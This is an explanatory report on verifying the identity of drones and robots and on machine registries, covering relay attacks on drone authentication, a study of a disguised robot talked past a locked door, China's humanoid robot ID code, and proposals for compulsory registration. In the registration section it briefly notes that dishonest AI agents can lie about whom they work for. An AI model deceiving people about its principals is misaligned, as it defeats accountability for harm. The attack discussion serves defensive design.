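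2. The phone's motion sensor records its acceleration while the drone films the user.
3. Software tracks the flashlight through the video and calculates its acceleration from its changing position.
4. The phone and the drone exchange the results and scale them to the same range.
5. Each device checks whether the two curves rise and fall together and whether their peaks occur at the same moments.

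In a relay attack, the courier's drone films the accomplice, not the sender. The phone rejects the drone because the data it receives doesn't match its own movement. To succeed, the accomplice has to copy the sender's wave as it happens, but people usually take more than 200 milliseconds to react to what they see. The system can detect that delay because it keeps the two devices' clocks within about two milliseconds of each other.

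Twenty people aged 18 to 67 tested G2Auth from five metres away. The equal error rate was 1.6%, and the software lost track of the flashlight in 2% of daytime attempts. Because of these two errors, about 3.5% of genuine users would have to wave again.

Wu and colleagues tested imitation by pairing ten attackers with ten victims. Each attacker stood a metre from the victim and so had a better view than an accomplice would get through a drone's camera.

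| Attackers | Victim waved without pausing | Victim paused at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9% succeeded | 2% succeeded |
| Trained with videos of the victim and feedback | 26% succeeded | 4% succeeded |

Random pauses help because the attacker can't predict when the victim will start moving again. When victims paused three times, no trained attacker succeeded. But each figure in the table comes from at most 150 attempts, and under the Rule of 3, even 150 independent attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of 2%. Retries improve the attacker's chances. With a 4% chance per attempt, three independent attempts would give an 11.5% chance of at least one success.

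SyncGait, a system by Ling and colleagues, replaces the wave with the natural swing of the user's arm as they walk toward the drone. It works at more than 18 metres, so the drone can stay out of reach. The system compares the phone's movement with both the drone's video (a consistency check) and the enrolled user's usual walk (a gait check).

Only the consistency check helps against a relay. In the relay test, the gait check accepted 99.93% of attempts because the movement data came from the right user. The consistency check accepted 0.78%. Attackers who had studied the victim's walk and tried to copy it succeeded barely more often, in 0.80% of attempts, but this test involved only six pairs of people.

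Both papers exclude attacks in which a robot copies the user, citing a delay of 1.72 seconds when NAO, a small humanoid, imitated a person's wave. But at night G2Auth detects only the flashlight, so an attacker might succeed with a lamp on a fast motorised arm instead of a humanoid. An attacker could also show the courier's drone a live video of the sender on a screen. Wu and colleagues assume that delivery drones will have a defence against this, such as a thermal camera, which can distinguish a warm hand from a screen.

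| Method | What has to match | Tested range | Equal error rate | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2Auth | Sound of the motors | 4–8 m | 0.3% | Can't replay the sound without revealing a loudspeaker |
| G2Auth | Wave of the phone | 4–8 m | 1.6% | Can't copy the wave quickly enough |
| SyncGait, consistency check | Swing of the arm | 6–30 m | 0.5% | Can't copy the swing quickly enough |

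### Two drones overhead

A successful check may still leave doubt about which machine passed it. If the courier's drone and an impostor both hover five metres away, a distance measurement shows that the key is nearby but not which drone has it. H2Auth and G2Auth have the same problem, because both drones can hear the motors and see the user.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the courier's drone ask the user, through the phone, to stand directly under one of the drones, and then report whether the user is under the courier's drone. If the drones are hovering one above the other, the real one would move sideways, and a drone that followed it closely would be exposed as the impostor. Wu and Zeng suggest that the drone could wait until no others are nearby. The reported tests did not include any of these procedures.

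A similar approach could work on the ground. Someone facing three identical delivery robots could use an app to ask the right one to turn around or flash its lights. An impostor could copy the signal, but then two robots would respond and the user would know something was wrong. But if the real robot was out of sight, the impostor could copy its signal unnoticed, so the app would still need a defence against relays.

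### When a person is the checker

Most people who meet a robot have no app for checking it and have to judge by its appearance and behaviour. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works at two Harvard student residences. Residents needed a card to enter, and signs at the doors told them not to let others in behind them. Less than a week before the study began, students had also received an email warning of thieves who got in this way.

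The researchers placed a small wheeled robot by a locked door. A hidden operator controlled it. When someone approached, the robot asked in a synthetic voice to be let in or, in some trials, out. It could not open the door, so someone had to hold it or press the wheelchair-access button. In other trials the robot carried a box of cookies, wore the branding of an invented company called Robot Grub and said it was making a delivery. The study included 108 people in 72 trials, 47 with individuals and 25 with groups.

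| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To go out, undisguised | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To come in, undisguised | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To come in, posing as a food delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise had a large effect on people who were alone. Despite the small samples, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates don't overlap (7% to 43% without the disguise, 55% to 89% with it). Many people who met the undisguised robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. The cookies and the logo gave it an obvious purpose, although anyone could have bought the cookies and made the logo.

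Groups admitted the undisguised robot much more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have felt reassured by their companions or kept their doubts to themselves, but the study did not test these explanations.

Suspicion did not reliably keep the robot out. In 15 trials someone mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 13 of those people helped it. However, some may have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when the researchers asked about their concerns. The rate of helping was also not significantly different from that in the other trials.

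According to Harvard's engineering school, only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter. A member of one group asked it, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot repeated its request to enter, and the group let it in. Even if the robot had presented a credential, the residents would have had no way to check it.

People are also easily persuaded to let other people in. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The residents may therefore have treated the robot much as they would treat a stranger carrying a food delivery.

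The study is limited because it took place in March 2016 at one university, with one harmless-looking robot that was a novelty to many participants. One woman admitted she had let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. Delivery robots are more familiar now, which could make a disguise more convincing or people less eager to help.

Other studies suggest that people follow cues about a robot's role. Booth and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which all 26 participants followed a robot that was supposedly leading them to safety, including some it had earlier led along an obviously roundabout route. Several said its illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", had made it seem legitimate.

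In *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025) asked 35 students and staff at a Norwegian college to rate a robot receptionist. About 85% rated its cybersecurity positively, although people can learn almost nothing about how secure a robot's software is from a short conversation with it. A researcher had greeted the participants and told them about the study, which gave them a good reason to trust the robot. The study did not test whether participants would notice if someone replaced the robot with an impostor.

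## What would a machine identity registry contain, and how would it work?

A machine identity registry links a machine's identifier to facts such as its maker, operator, keys and status. A Harvard resident who doubted the Robot Grub delivery robot had no such registry to check. China launched one for humanoid robots in May 2026, and by June more than 28,000 robots had codes. The codes should make robots easier to trace, but published accounts of the scheme describe no way for a robot to prove that a code is its own.

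### What belongs in the record

A useful record would need facts from several parties, and each reader would need only some of them.

| Entry | Question it answers | Who should write it | Who needs to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, maker and model | Which machine is this? | Maker | Anyone |
| Current operator | Who is responsible for it now? | Old and new operators together | Police; the public needs a way to make contact |
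| Public keys and fingerprints | Is this the enrolled machine? | Maker, then approved repairers | Apps and sensors that check machines |
| Approved software versions | Is it running known software? | Maker | Operators and checking services |
| Status, such as recalled, stolen or scrapped | Should anyone still accept it? | Operator, maker, police or recycler | Anyone |
| Repairs and incidents | What has happened to it? | Whoever did the work or investigated | Owners, buyers and investigators |

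The operator entry matters most to a bystander, who may need to reach the company running a robot that is blocking a wheelchair ramp. The maker's name is much less help then, but it is useful when a whole model has faulty brakes. The operator entry can go out of date within a day.

No single party should control the whole record. A maker that could edit the repair history might blame an accident on a mechanic, and an operator might hide a missed service. A registry can limit this risk by letting each party add signed entries but not delete anyone else's.

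### China's 29-character code

On May 22, 2026, a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform in Beijing for managing humanoid robots from production to recycling. It published a standard at the same time. Chen (2026), in *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*, a report for the *Global Times*, gives the fullest account of the code at the centre of the standard. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) adds the position of each part:

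| Characters | Part | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country code | Place of origin |
| 3–6 | Enterprise code | Maker |
| 7–12 | Product model code | Model and technical features |
| 13–29 | Serial number | The individual robot within its model |

An invented example is CN ABCD HR0001 00000000000000012. The first part is a standard two-character country code. *Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes a mixture of numerals and English letters, although many reports call this a 29-digit code. If makers can use all 26 letters and 10 numerals, the four-character enterprise code has room for about 1.7 million companies.

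The committee consulted more than 50 makers. Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Chen that the technology was not the hard part. The leading makers already had their own numbering systems, so the committee let them define some of the code's content.

Reports disagree about what the code contains. According to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, the code captures a robot's AI capability level and training history, with extra characters for operational data. The code's four parts leave no obvious room for this information, and a permanent code can't record changing data such as battery wear, which would have to be stored on the platform. *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* (Ticong, 2026) describes a scheme like this in Hubei province, where live operating data would feed into a management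 platform that could warn of worn parts.

Reports also disagree about who launched the system. The Next Web credits an innovation centre in Hubei, while Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* credits the ministry's committee. The reports may have treated several announcements as one. In mid-May, Ticong reported that official numbering in Hubei would probably wait for national standards. Zhang's *Hubei spearheads humanoid robot “ID” registration* (2026) reports that the Hubei centre had already started registering robots by May 28, before anywhere else in China. Another innovation centre announced a platform with the same name in Shanghai on June 16.

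The figure of 28,000 robots shows little about how quickly makers adopted the code after the launch. The state broadcaster CGTN reported that companies had issued the codes since the launch, but Chen gave the same figure on launch day, so the coding must have started earlier. The figure was still the same on June 9. It covered just over 200 models, while the ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Perhaps half of the models had codes, although some of the others may never have gone on sale.

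Jiang describes the scheme as covering human-shaped robots that walk on two legs, which would leave out other machines people meet in public, such as drones, driverless cars and wheeled food-delivery robots.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Suppose a courier in China buys a humanoid robot to carry parcels up to people's flats. The robot's record begins at the factory. Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the institute where Dong works, summed up the rule as "no code, no leaving the factory". If the registry also supported authentication, the maker would enrol the robot's public key at this point.

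All humanoid robots sold or used in China must be on file in the product information system. If a maker finds a common defect, it must recall the robots immediately and update their filings. The code should help because the maker can search for a model and a range of serial numbers.

It is less helpful for deciding who caused an accident. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, said an accident might be due to a user's mistake or a product defect, as Zhou reported in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026), an article from the news agency Xinhua. Xie argued that responsibility is hard to settle without real-time, trustworthy data. The code can link an investigator to the right logs, but someone still has to protect those logs from editing.

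Under the standard, a service provider that repairs humanoid robots must be qualified to maintain them. Before replacing a key part, it needs authorisation from what Zhou calls the managing party. After replacing the part, it must bind the code to the robot again and retest it.

Rebinding would also help with machine biometrics, since a repair can change a machine's sound or radio fingerprint. The repairer would replace the fingerprint on file, and the machine would keep its number.

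But a dishonest repairer could use the repair to bind the courier's code to another robot. One safeguard is to have the robot's old key sign its new one before the repairer removes the old chip. If the chip has already failed, someone will have to identify the robot by inspecting its other numbered parts.

The registry also has to define which parts determine a machine's identity. Britain's vehicle licensing agency for many years used a points system for rebuilt cars. To keep its registration number, a car needed at least eight points. Five came from the chassis or bodyshell, which had to be original or new and unmodified, and only one came from the engine. A car could therefore keep its number with a different engine, but not with a chassis from another car.

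A humanoid robot has no obvious core part to which a registry could assign an identity number. If the number belonged to the main computer, a thief could transfer it to another body by moving the computer. If it belonged to the frame, the robot could get a new computer and behave quite differently under the same number. A safer record would list the frame, computer and security chip separately, so that a checker could see which had changed.

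A software update can change a robot's behaviour more than a new arm would. Yu listed algorithm upgrades among the areas where responsibility is unclear, but Zhou mentions rebinding and retesting only for key parts. Remote attestation could show which software version a robot had loaded, while a technician's service note would soon be out of date.

**Resale.** When the courier sells the robot, its code stays the same but the responsible party changes. The seller and the buyer should both confirm the change, so that neither can assign a troublesome robot to a stranger. The buyer should also replace the robot's keys, in case the seller kept copies. In Hubei, a new owner could check the robot's service history before putting it back to work. Ticong suggests this would reduce the need to test it from scratch. The published accounts of the national standard don't explain how the platform would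 record a private resale.

They don't cover theft either. The owner would need to be able to mark the robot as stolen within minutes, and checkers would need to see the change quickly. But a rival could make a false report to take a fleet out of service. The registry could accept an owner's report as a temporary warning and require a police reference number before making it permanent.

**Scrapping.** Before recycling a robot, the recycler should erase its stored data and undo all its bindings. This includes erasing any private keys, which a buyer of scrap could otherwise use to impersonate the robot. Qualified firms must handle hazardous parts such as batteries, and nobody may refurbish a scrapped robot and put it back on the market. The registry should keep the robot's code on file, marked as scrapped, and never reissue it, so that the code triggers an alert if it turns up on a working robot.

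### Is the Chinese code compulsory?

CGTN makes the strongest claim about the code's legal force, reporting that the new standard enforces a strict "no code, no market access" rule. Chen and Zhou also write that companies "must" meet its requirements. However, Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reported in June that only group standards existed and mandatory national standards were still in development.

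This probably explains the disagreement. In China, an industry association or similar body issues a group standard, and companies choose whether to adopt it. "Must" in such a standard describes what a company has to do to comply, and does not by itself make it illegal to sell a robot without a code.

The ministry's later plans support this reading. From August 25 to September 23, 2026, it consulted on a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid robot standards. People's Daily Online reports that the draft would standardise unique identifiers, coding rules and identification mechanisms, with at least 100 key standards by 2028. The guideline is a plan for writing standards, so even a final version would not necessarily oblige anyone to use the code.

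On this evidence, the code was still a voluntary standard in autumn 2026, but its strong official backing may make it hard to avoid in practice. More than 30 leading companies have signed agreements to join, as have cities including Beijing and Wuhan. Unitree, whose G1 robots had the security flaws described earlier, has connected all its machines to the platform. A maker that wants to sell to one of those cities may need the code even if the law doesn't require it.

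### The code can identify a robot without proving anything

Guangming Daily describes a person scanning a robot's "ID card" with a phone in the street to see its manufacturer, model and production date. Beijing Daily reported later in June that the cards had not yet been introduced. If they are printed codes, a thief could photograph the code on the courier's robot and print it on another robot of the same model. A phone scanning the copy would then retrieve a genuine record that matched the second robot's appearance.

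Looking up the code would still expose an invented number or one copied from a different-looking robot, but not one copied from a robot that looks the same. The scan in Guangming Daily's example also identifies the robot's maker but not its operator, so a sender could not use it to check that the robot works for the courier.

A registry can prevent anyone from altering the number on file without stopping people from copying it. Official descriptions of the code as unchangeable therefore don't address copying. For example, Securities Times' *“一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证*, which covers the Shanghai announcement of June 16, calls the code tamper-proof.

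The Shanghai centre also announced a "black box U-shield" for robots. "U-shield" is a common Chinese name for the USB devices, each holding a private key, that banks give customers to authorise online payments. The name suggests that a robot might carry its own key, which it could use to sign a new challenge from the phone. But Securities Times gives no technical details and doesn't report whether the device is connected to the code. Guangming Daily lists identity recognition among the standards still to be developed.

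Until robots can answer a challenge, the platform could detect some copied codes by logging scans. If people scanned the same code in Wuhan and Chengdu ten minutes apart, at least one of the robots would be a fake. But a copy used in the same neighbourhood as the original might go unnoticed, and the log would also record where each robot had been working.

### A registry based on scarce chips

Drake's Agent Identity Registry System starts from cryptographic proof instead. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and is not a standard. Drake revised it in October 2026, and it will expire in April 2027 unless updated. Drake's company, 1id.com, runs an implementation, so Drake has an interest in seeing the design adopted.

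Each identity in this system has a permanent identifier made of "id-" and 20 random consonants, in four groups of five. Unlike the Chinese code, it contains no information about the maker or model. There are about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> combinations, so even with a billion identities on file, a random guess would match one of them about once in 38 quadrillion attempts. A machine has to use a key to prove that an identifier is its own.

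The hardware that holds or vouches for the key is called an anchor. At the highest level of assurance, the anchor is a TPM, a common type of security chip. A company called a registrar enrols the machine in four main steps:

1. The registrar checks a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for a key built into the chip.
2. It encrypts a random secret so that only the chip with that key can decrypt it.
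3. The chip re-creates its built-in key and creates a second key for everyday signing. It uses the secret to authenticate its replies, which shows that both keys come from the same chip.
4. The registrar calculates a hash of the built-in public key and checks whether it is already on file for another identity. If it is, the registrar refuses the enrolment.

One chip often has several certified keys. If registrars accepted any of them in the first step, someone could get a separate identity for each key. Drake therefore requires every registrar to use the same type of built-in key.

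Not every machine has a suitable chip, so the system has five tiers of assurance:

| Tier | What protects the key | Does each identity need its own physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | TPM chip certified by its manufacturer | Yes |
| Portable | Certified smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | Protected part of a processor | No |
| Virtual | Cloud service or virtual chip | No |
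| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

The top two tiers make a Sybil attack expensive. But in the enclave tier, some processors can't prove to an outside registrar that they are protecting a key, so the registrar may have to take the owner's word for it. Drake acknowledges that a key in ordinary software could produce the same evidence.

Even a top-tier identity doesn't always belong to just one robot. An owner can plug a portable token into a different robot, and the identity will move with it. The owner can also enrol several chips under the same identity, for backup or extra capacity, so two robots could give valid proof of the same identity at once. Drake's design includes an irreversible lock that limits an identity to a single anchor. It would be sensible to require that lock for robots in the street, at least if the anchor is a chip fixed inside the body.

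This flexibility makes repairs easier. If the courier has enrolled a second chip, the robot can keep its identity after losing the first. However, the registry never allows a chip to be reused for another identity, even after its robot is scrapped. A mechanic could fit a circuit board from a scrapped robot, but the TPM on that board could not support the repaired robot's identity at the sovereign tier.

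### Competing registrars and permanent identities

Drake's system divides the work in the same way as the internet's domain name system. Many registrars would compete to enrol machines and issue credentials, and a machine could switch registrar without changing its identifier. A single registry operator would keep the central database, because the same chip could obtain an identity in each of two independent databases. A governance authority would accredit registrars and decide which chip manufacturers to trust.

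That authority doesn't exist yet, so the draft provides for an interim registry operator. Competition also has a drawback for the person checking a machine, who has to trust that the registrar enrolled it properly. A careless registrar could give software keys a sovereign rating, and its credentials would look the same as a careful registrar's.

No one in the system can erase, reassign or revoke an identity. The authority can suspend a registrar, and its machines must then move to another registrar to restore service. If a chip manufacturer's certificates become unreliable, the authority can stop that manufacturer's chips from supporting a high tier. An owner can retire an identity, but its record remains.

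This permanence would prevent an official from erasing a machine's history, but it also limits what the registry can do about theft. The record can list a machine as operational or retired, but not as stolen. A thief who took the courier's robot with its chip intact could keep proving the robot's identity, and the courier would have to warn people through some other service.

The central record also excludes the operator's contact details, the machine's capabilities and its reputation. Other organisations could publish these under the same identifier, and each checker would decide which organisations to trust. A pedestrian could therefore verify a robot's identity through this registry without learning how to contact its operator.

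### Number plates and contact labels

Vehicle registration uses one number for a car's identity and another for its current registration. The maker assigns the vehicle identification number, which normally stays with the car for life. The authorities issue the number plate, which may change, and keep a register that links both numbers to whoever is responsible for the car. A bystander can read the plate, but US federal law restricts access to the owner's personal details.

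Neither number is cryptographic, and thieves sometimes disguise a stolen car with numbers copied from a similar one. The system is still useful because a police officer can stop the car and check the plate, the number on the body, the model and the colour against the register, and a thief has to make them all match. Robots could also have matching numbers on several parts, which would help an officer or a mechanic but not someone watching a drone 50 metres up.

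Some US states take a simpler approach to delivery robots on pavements. Texas, for example, requires each robot to carry a marker with the owner's name, contact information and a unique identification number. Someone who finds the robot blocking a ramp can contact the owner without an app or database access.

| System | What a bystander can read | Does it identify who is responsible now? | Can the machine prove its identity? |
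|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle registration | Plate number | Yes, but access is restricted | No |
| Texas delivery robot marker | Owner's name, contact information and robot's number | Yes, if the marker is genuine and current | No |
| China's humanoid robot code | Maker, model and production date, by phone scan | Not from the code | No published method |
| Drake's registry | Random identifier and its public record | No | Yes, by signing with an enrolled key |

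A contact label is as easy to forge as Robot Grub's logo. If a suspicious resident called the number on the robot, the forger could answer and confirm the delivery. With a registry, the resident could instead look up the supposed owner's number and call the real company, which would at least know whether it had sent a robot to that address.

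## Should autonomous machines have to be registered?

The case for compulsory registration is strongest for machines that companies run in public places, because pedestrians can't choose which robots they meet on the pavement. Customers, by contrast, can refuse to use a courier whose drones aren't in any registry. The case is weaker for machines owned by individuals, because a detailed record of a machine can also reveal how its owner lives.

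### Who has called for registration

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for an EU-wide system for registering advanced robots "where relevant and necessary for specific categories". The system's main stated purpose was to make robots traceable. The Parliament also asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider giving each robot a public registration number linked to a compensation fund. Anyone dealing with the robot could then have looked up who had paid into the fund and how much it would cover for damaged property. The Commission didn't have to follow the resolution but had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

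No such registry followed. The EU first planned mainly to reform the rules on who pays for harm, but after a new Commission took office in December 2019, the priority became the AI Act, which sets safety requirements in advance, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but dropped it in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It confirmed the decision that August (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). The directive dealt with evidence and proof, so it would not have created a registry anyway. A registry may also have seemed less urgent by then, because robots had spread into public places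 more slowly than expected, as *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* notes.

Silicon Valley Robotics, a US industry association, made a simpler proposal. Its article *Why we need a robot registry* (Robohub, 2020) recommends licence plates for robots in public spaces and a database of their owners and operators. In *The 5 Laws of Robotics*, the association argues that people should be able to find out who owns or operates a robot even if they are only sharing a pavement with it, and points out that almost every other vehicle already has to be registered in some form.

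In Brooklyn Law School's *The New Laws of Robotics*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes that robots and AI systems "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". Pasquale argues that some person or organisation should answer for a robot even if it escapes its maker's control. In an interview for The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), Pasquale complained that the authorities fine companies without making any individual pay, a problem that a registry listing only company names would not solve.

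The most detailed argument for compulsory registration concerns AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for its users. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make it in *How to Count AIs*. When an agent causes harm, a court first has to establish which agent did it and who was behind it. Owners would rather be hard to trace, because a link to the agent exposes them to claims, so Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fall short. Dishonest agents can lie about whom they work for. Some of the people who deal with them want anonymity too, and others prefer not to check because ignorance protects them from blame. Strangers harmed in an accident have no chance to check beforehand.

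The point about strangers applies directly to physical machines. Arbel and colleagues' examples include a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle and a neighbour whose property an autonomous drone damages. Other parts of their argument apply less well. Software agents are hard to count because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear, whereas a delivery robot has a body that can carry a number. But one program may control hundreds of robots, so a registry of robots might not identify the software at fault.

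Arbel and colleagues also want agents to act through a new kind of company, which AI would run and humans would own. The company could lose its property if its agents caused harm, which would give the agents a reason to behave well even when no human could stop them. A registry of street robots doesn't require such companies. In its resolution, the Parliament suggested considering a legal status for robots in the long run, but held that for now a human must be responsible.

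### Finding whoever is responsible

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist and drives away. For a registry to help, the robot must carry a number that the cyclist can read in a few seconds, and the registry must link that number to whoever was operating the robot at the time. The registry must also keep past operators' entries with their dates, or it would identify the wrong company if the robot were sold a week after the accident. It should also list the insurer, in case the operator has no money.

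Even a perfect record gives the cyclist only a name to start from. The owner, the company that hired the robot and the software developer may all blame one another. Bertolini argues that because such disputes are so costly and uncertain, a single operator should pay for harm caused by high-risk systems, regardless of fault. The operator, defined as whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, could then try to recover the money from other companies involved. Under this rule, the registry's operator entry would almost settle whom the cyclist should claim against. Under a fault-based rule, the cyclist would still have to show what went wrong, probably using logs that the operator holds.

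Registration may do more to compensate victims than to prevent accidents. Bertolini finds no evidence that Europe's product liability rules have made manufacturers invest more in safety, and gives safety laws and reputation more credit for that investment. Operators might respond differently from manufacturers, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about Arbel and colleagues' claim that owners will take more care if they can be traced.

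### Recalls, impostors and complaints

A recall requires different information, namely the model, the serial number, the batch of important parts such as batteries, and the operator's current address. None of it has to be public. The maker's sales list may be enough until owners start reselling. If a maker has sold 10,000 robots and 3,000 have changed hands, the list reaches at most 7,000 current owners. A registry that 80% of the second-hand buyers had joined would reach another 2,400. Owners have reason to register because they would want to know about a faulty battery. But a battery fire can also spread to neighbours, who have no say in whether the owner registers.

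Exposing unauthorised machines is the most demanding use of a registry. Almost every legitimate robot has to be in the registry, or a robot's absence from it wouldn't be suspicious. The registry also needs each machine's public key, or an impostor could copy a number. Finally, it has to record what each machine may do, since being registered doesn't give a robot permission to enter a hospital. Arbel and colleagues suggest listing permissions for software agents, such as a spending limit or an expiry date, so that a check would reject any action outside them. A delivery robot's entry might allow it to use the pavements of one district until the end of March.

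Handling a complaint requires much less. The machine must have a readable number, and the registry must be able to forward a message to the operator, which it could do without revealing the operator's name. Someone also has to make sure the operator replies. Silicon Valley Robotics recommends ombudspeople to liaise between the public, policymakers and the industry, but liaising alone would not oblige a company to answer. A law could set deadlines, perhaps ten minutes for a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp and a week for a noise complaint.

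### Hostile operators won't register

Much of the harm from autonomous machines will come from ordinary companies whose machines break down or whose staff make mistakes, and most of those companies will register if the law requires it. A thief won't register a drone before using it to steal a parcel, but compulsory registration would give police a simple reason to stop an unregistered machine, without having to prove what its operator intended. As with Remote ID, this helps only if someone can detect the machines that don't comply.

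Arbel and colleagues would also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and might make them share liability if they didn't. For robots, the duty to check could fall on repairers, insurers and building managers. That would make it hard to run an unregistered fleet for years, but would hardly affect someone who needed one drone for an afternoon.

According to the Brooklyn Law School article, anyone who hacks a robot's built-in constraints should be responsible for what it does next. That seems fair, but the registry would still list the courier whose robot was hijacked. Police should therefore use the entry to decide whom to ask first, not as proof of guilt.

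### Records can expose owners and bystanders

China's platform tracks where humanoid robots work and how worn their joints are, according to The Next Web. If a robot helps someone at home, a log of its working hours might show when that person is out or how ill they are. The robot's cameras may also record visitors and passers-by without their consent. In its resolution, the Parliament warned about robots in private spaces that can collect and send sensitive data. But it also wanted advanced robots to have a "black box" that recorded every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions.

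Tracing an operator requires very little of this data. A robot that reported its position every minute would add 525,600 entries to its record in a year, while its operator might change once in that time. The registry could be limited to the operator's details. The operator would keep the position logs for a set period and have to hand them over if a court ordered it after an accident.

This arrangement would let a dishonest operator edit the logs. To make editing detectable, the robot could send the registry a hash of each day's log. The hash would reveal almost nothing about what the robot did, but an investigator could later check whether the log still matched it. The hash would not help if the robot had recorded false data.

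A central database is also a target for attackers, even if it contains no logs. They might read it to get a list of homes with expensive robots, or do more damage by changing it, for example by marking a competitor's whole fleet as stolen.

The best defence against theft of the data is to store less of it. The registry can keep the public keys, because stealing them wouldn't let anyone impersonate a machine. A separate organisation could hold the operators' names, much as the US design for vehicle certificates divides information between two authorities.

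False entries are harder to prevent. Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to the certificate system that web browsers use billions of times a day to check websites' identities. The scale of that system is good evidence that a registry could handle the traffic. But attackers have broken into certificate authorities before, so a machine registry would need a quick way to detect and reverse false entries.

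### What counts as a robot, and who pays?

EUnited Robotics, a European industry association, complained that the European Parliament's plan lumped together self-driving cars, medical devices, toys, industrial robots and software (Heney, 2017, *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*).

The resolution defined a smart robot loosely. The main features it listed were autonomy gained through sensors or data exchange, adaptation to the environment and at least a minor physical form. Learning was optional, so a robot vacuum cleaner would arguably qualify. The annex to the same resolution lists learning without calling it optional, which might exclude the vacuum cleaner. A remotely steered humanoid might not count as autonomous, although a pedestrian it walked into would have just as much need to trace its operator.

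A law could avoid this problem by defining the situation instead of the robot. It could cover any powered machine above a certain weight that moves through a public place with nobody on board or beside it. That would include the remote-controlled humanoid but not the vacuum cleaner or a factory's robot arm. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a robot that follows its owner to the shops.

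EUnited also predicted that compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and registration would impose "huge costs and enormous bureaucracy" on small firms without any benefit. It gave no estimate for registration alone, and as an industry association, it has an interest in lighter rules. Silicon Valley Robotics, another industry group, supported a registry, perhaps because its version focused on public spaces and did not include a compensation fund.

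Registration could cost small makers much more per robot than large ones. Suppose the paperwork for each new model costs €20,000. A company that sells 10,000 robots spends €2 on each, while a company that sells 50 spends €400. A hobbyist who builds a single robot pays the whole €20,000. Lawmakers could avoid most of this disparity by charging a small fee per machine and letting hobbyists register as owners without submitting technical documents.

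Costs would also multiply if every country or county set up its own registry. Bertolini warns of similar fragmentation in liability law, where Germany already has its own legislation on automated driving. A courier that crosses borders would benefit from one shared registry, or from an agreement between authorities to accept each other's entries.

Insurers had a different objection to the Parliament's plan. In EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade body Insurance Europe said that compulsory insurance works only in specific cases, for instance where insurers have sufficient claims data. A registry could help by showing how many robots of each model are in use, which insurers need to know to interpret the number of claims. Ten claims a year would be alarming for a model with 100 robots in use but not for one with 100,000.

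### A registered robot may look safer than it is

People may take a registration number as a sign that someone has tested the robot. In the Harvard experiment, people let the robot inside in most trials when it was disguised as a Robot Grub machine. An official-looking plate might persuade even more people.

Supporters of registration could reply that nobody assumes a car has good brakes because it has a number plate. But people have had a century to get used to number plates, and many countries inspect cars separately. A robot's label could say "registered to" and the company's name, without words such as "approved". If the robot had also passed a safety test, it could display a separate mark with an expiry date. The Harvard experiment didn't test labels like these, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

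### Narrower rules

A city could license companies instead of registering each machine. On August 11, 2026, San Mateo County in California approved a resolution to require permits for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The resolution also covers emergency kill switches, fire safety and the tracking of job losses. The county could spend the permit fees on equipment for fighting battery fires.

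A permit gives officials a company to call, and a fleet of 200 robots needs only one record. But a bystander won't know which company to complain about unless each robot carries its operator's name. A permit system for commercial robots also leaves out privately owned ones.

That July, the US government took the much blunter approach of banning foreign-made humanoid robots, as Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported. Such a ban limits which robots can enter the market, but it doesn't help anyone find out who operates the robots that remain legal.

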